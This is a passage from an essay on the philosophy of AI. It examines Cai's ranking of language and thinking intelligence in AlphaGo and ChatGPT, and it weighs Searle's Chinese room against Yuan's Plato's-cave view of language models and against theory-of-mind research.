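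This is a large change from 2016, when he and Xue treated language as the dividing line between human and artificial intelligence. But he still used the five levels, now to assess ChatGPT, and still considered language the foundation of higher-order cognition. That is probably why ChatGPT impressed him so much. On that view, a machine that can talk is closer to human intelligence than one that can only play Go.

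The ranking still causes a problem for the scheme. Cai calls AlphaGo a "thinking" AI and ChatGPT a "language" AI, but in his ranking thinking is the higher level and depends on language, which AlphaGo did not have. Either AlphaGo wasn't thinking in Cai's sense, or a machine can think without language and the lower level is not always the basis of the higher one. The first answer would damage his theory less, but he would have to stop calling AlphaGo a "thinking" AI.

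No paper on AI by Cai from 2025 or 2026 could be confirmed.

### Do the machines understand?

Cai credits ChatGPT with language intelligence, but he could accept everything that AI systems now do and still say that they understand nothing. Better performance won't refute him, because the dispute is over what understanding requires besides performance.

Yuan (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models actually get right?"), argues that a language model is not a Chinese room. He compares its position to that of the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know the world only by its shadows. Text is the shadow, and the model uses it to rebuild an approximate picture of the world. For example, a model trained on enough sentences containing the words "table" and "hungry" can learn how people use tables and what they do when they are hungry, without having touched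 a table or felt hunger.

This is a good objection to the picture of a man looking up symbols in a rulebook, which suggests that nothing in the room corresponds to tables or hunger, but it doesn't defeat Searle's main premise. He could reply that a model of the world made of numbers is only more syntax, and that someone could work through those numbers by hand without learning what a table is. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what gives a symbol its meaning. If meaning comes from a symbol's connections to other symbols and to the world, language models have at least some of what they need, though they may have none of it if meaning requires consciousness or something else that only brains produce. In 2023 Yuan himself held that effective language use has to be embodied, which is close to the robot reply.

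Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, raises a similar problem. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *大语言模型的人工心理理论* ("Artificial theory of mind in large language models") and concluded that the models perform similarly to humans but through essentially different processes. This gives some support to Cai and Xue's view that human and artificial intelligence belong to different categories. But a different process can still produce a real ability. Cai and Xue mention that planes can fly, and planes really do fly even though they don't flap their wings.

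They prefer a comparison with digestion, which a computer can simulate in detail without ever enjoying a hamburger or a steamed bun. Simulated digestion leaves out the food, but a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. Cai's argument requires understanding to be more like digestion than arithmetic. The Chinese room supports that intuitively but does little to explain why it would be so.
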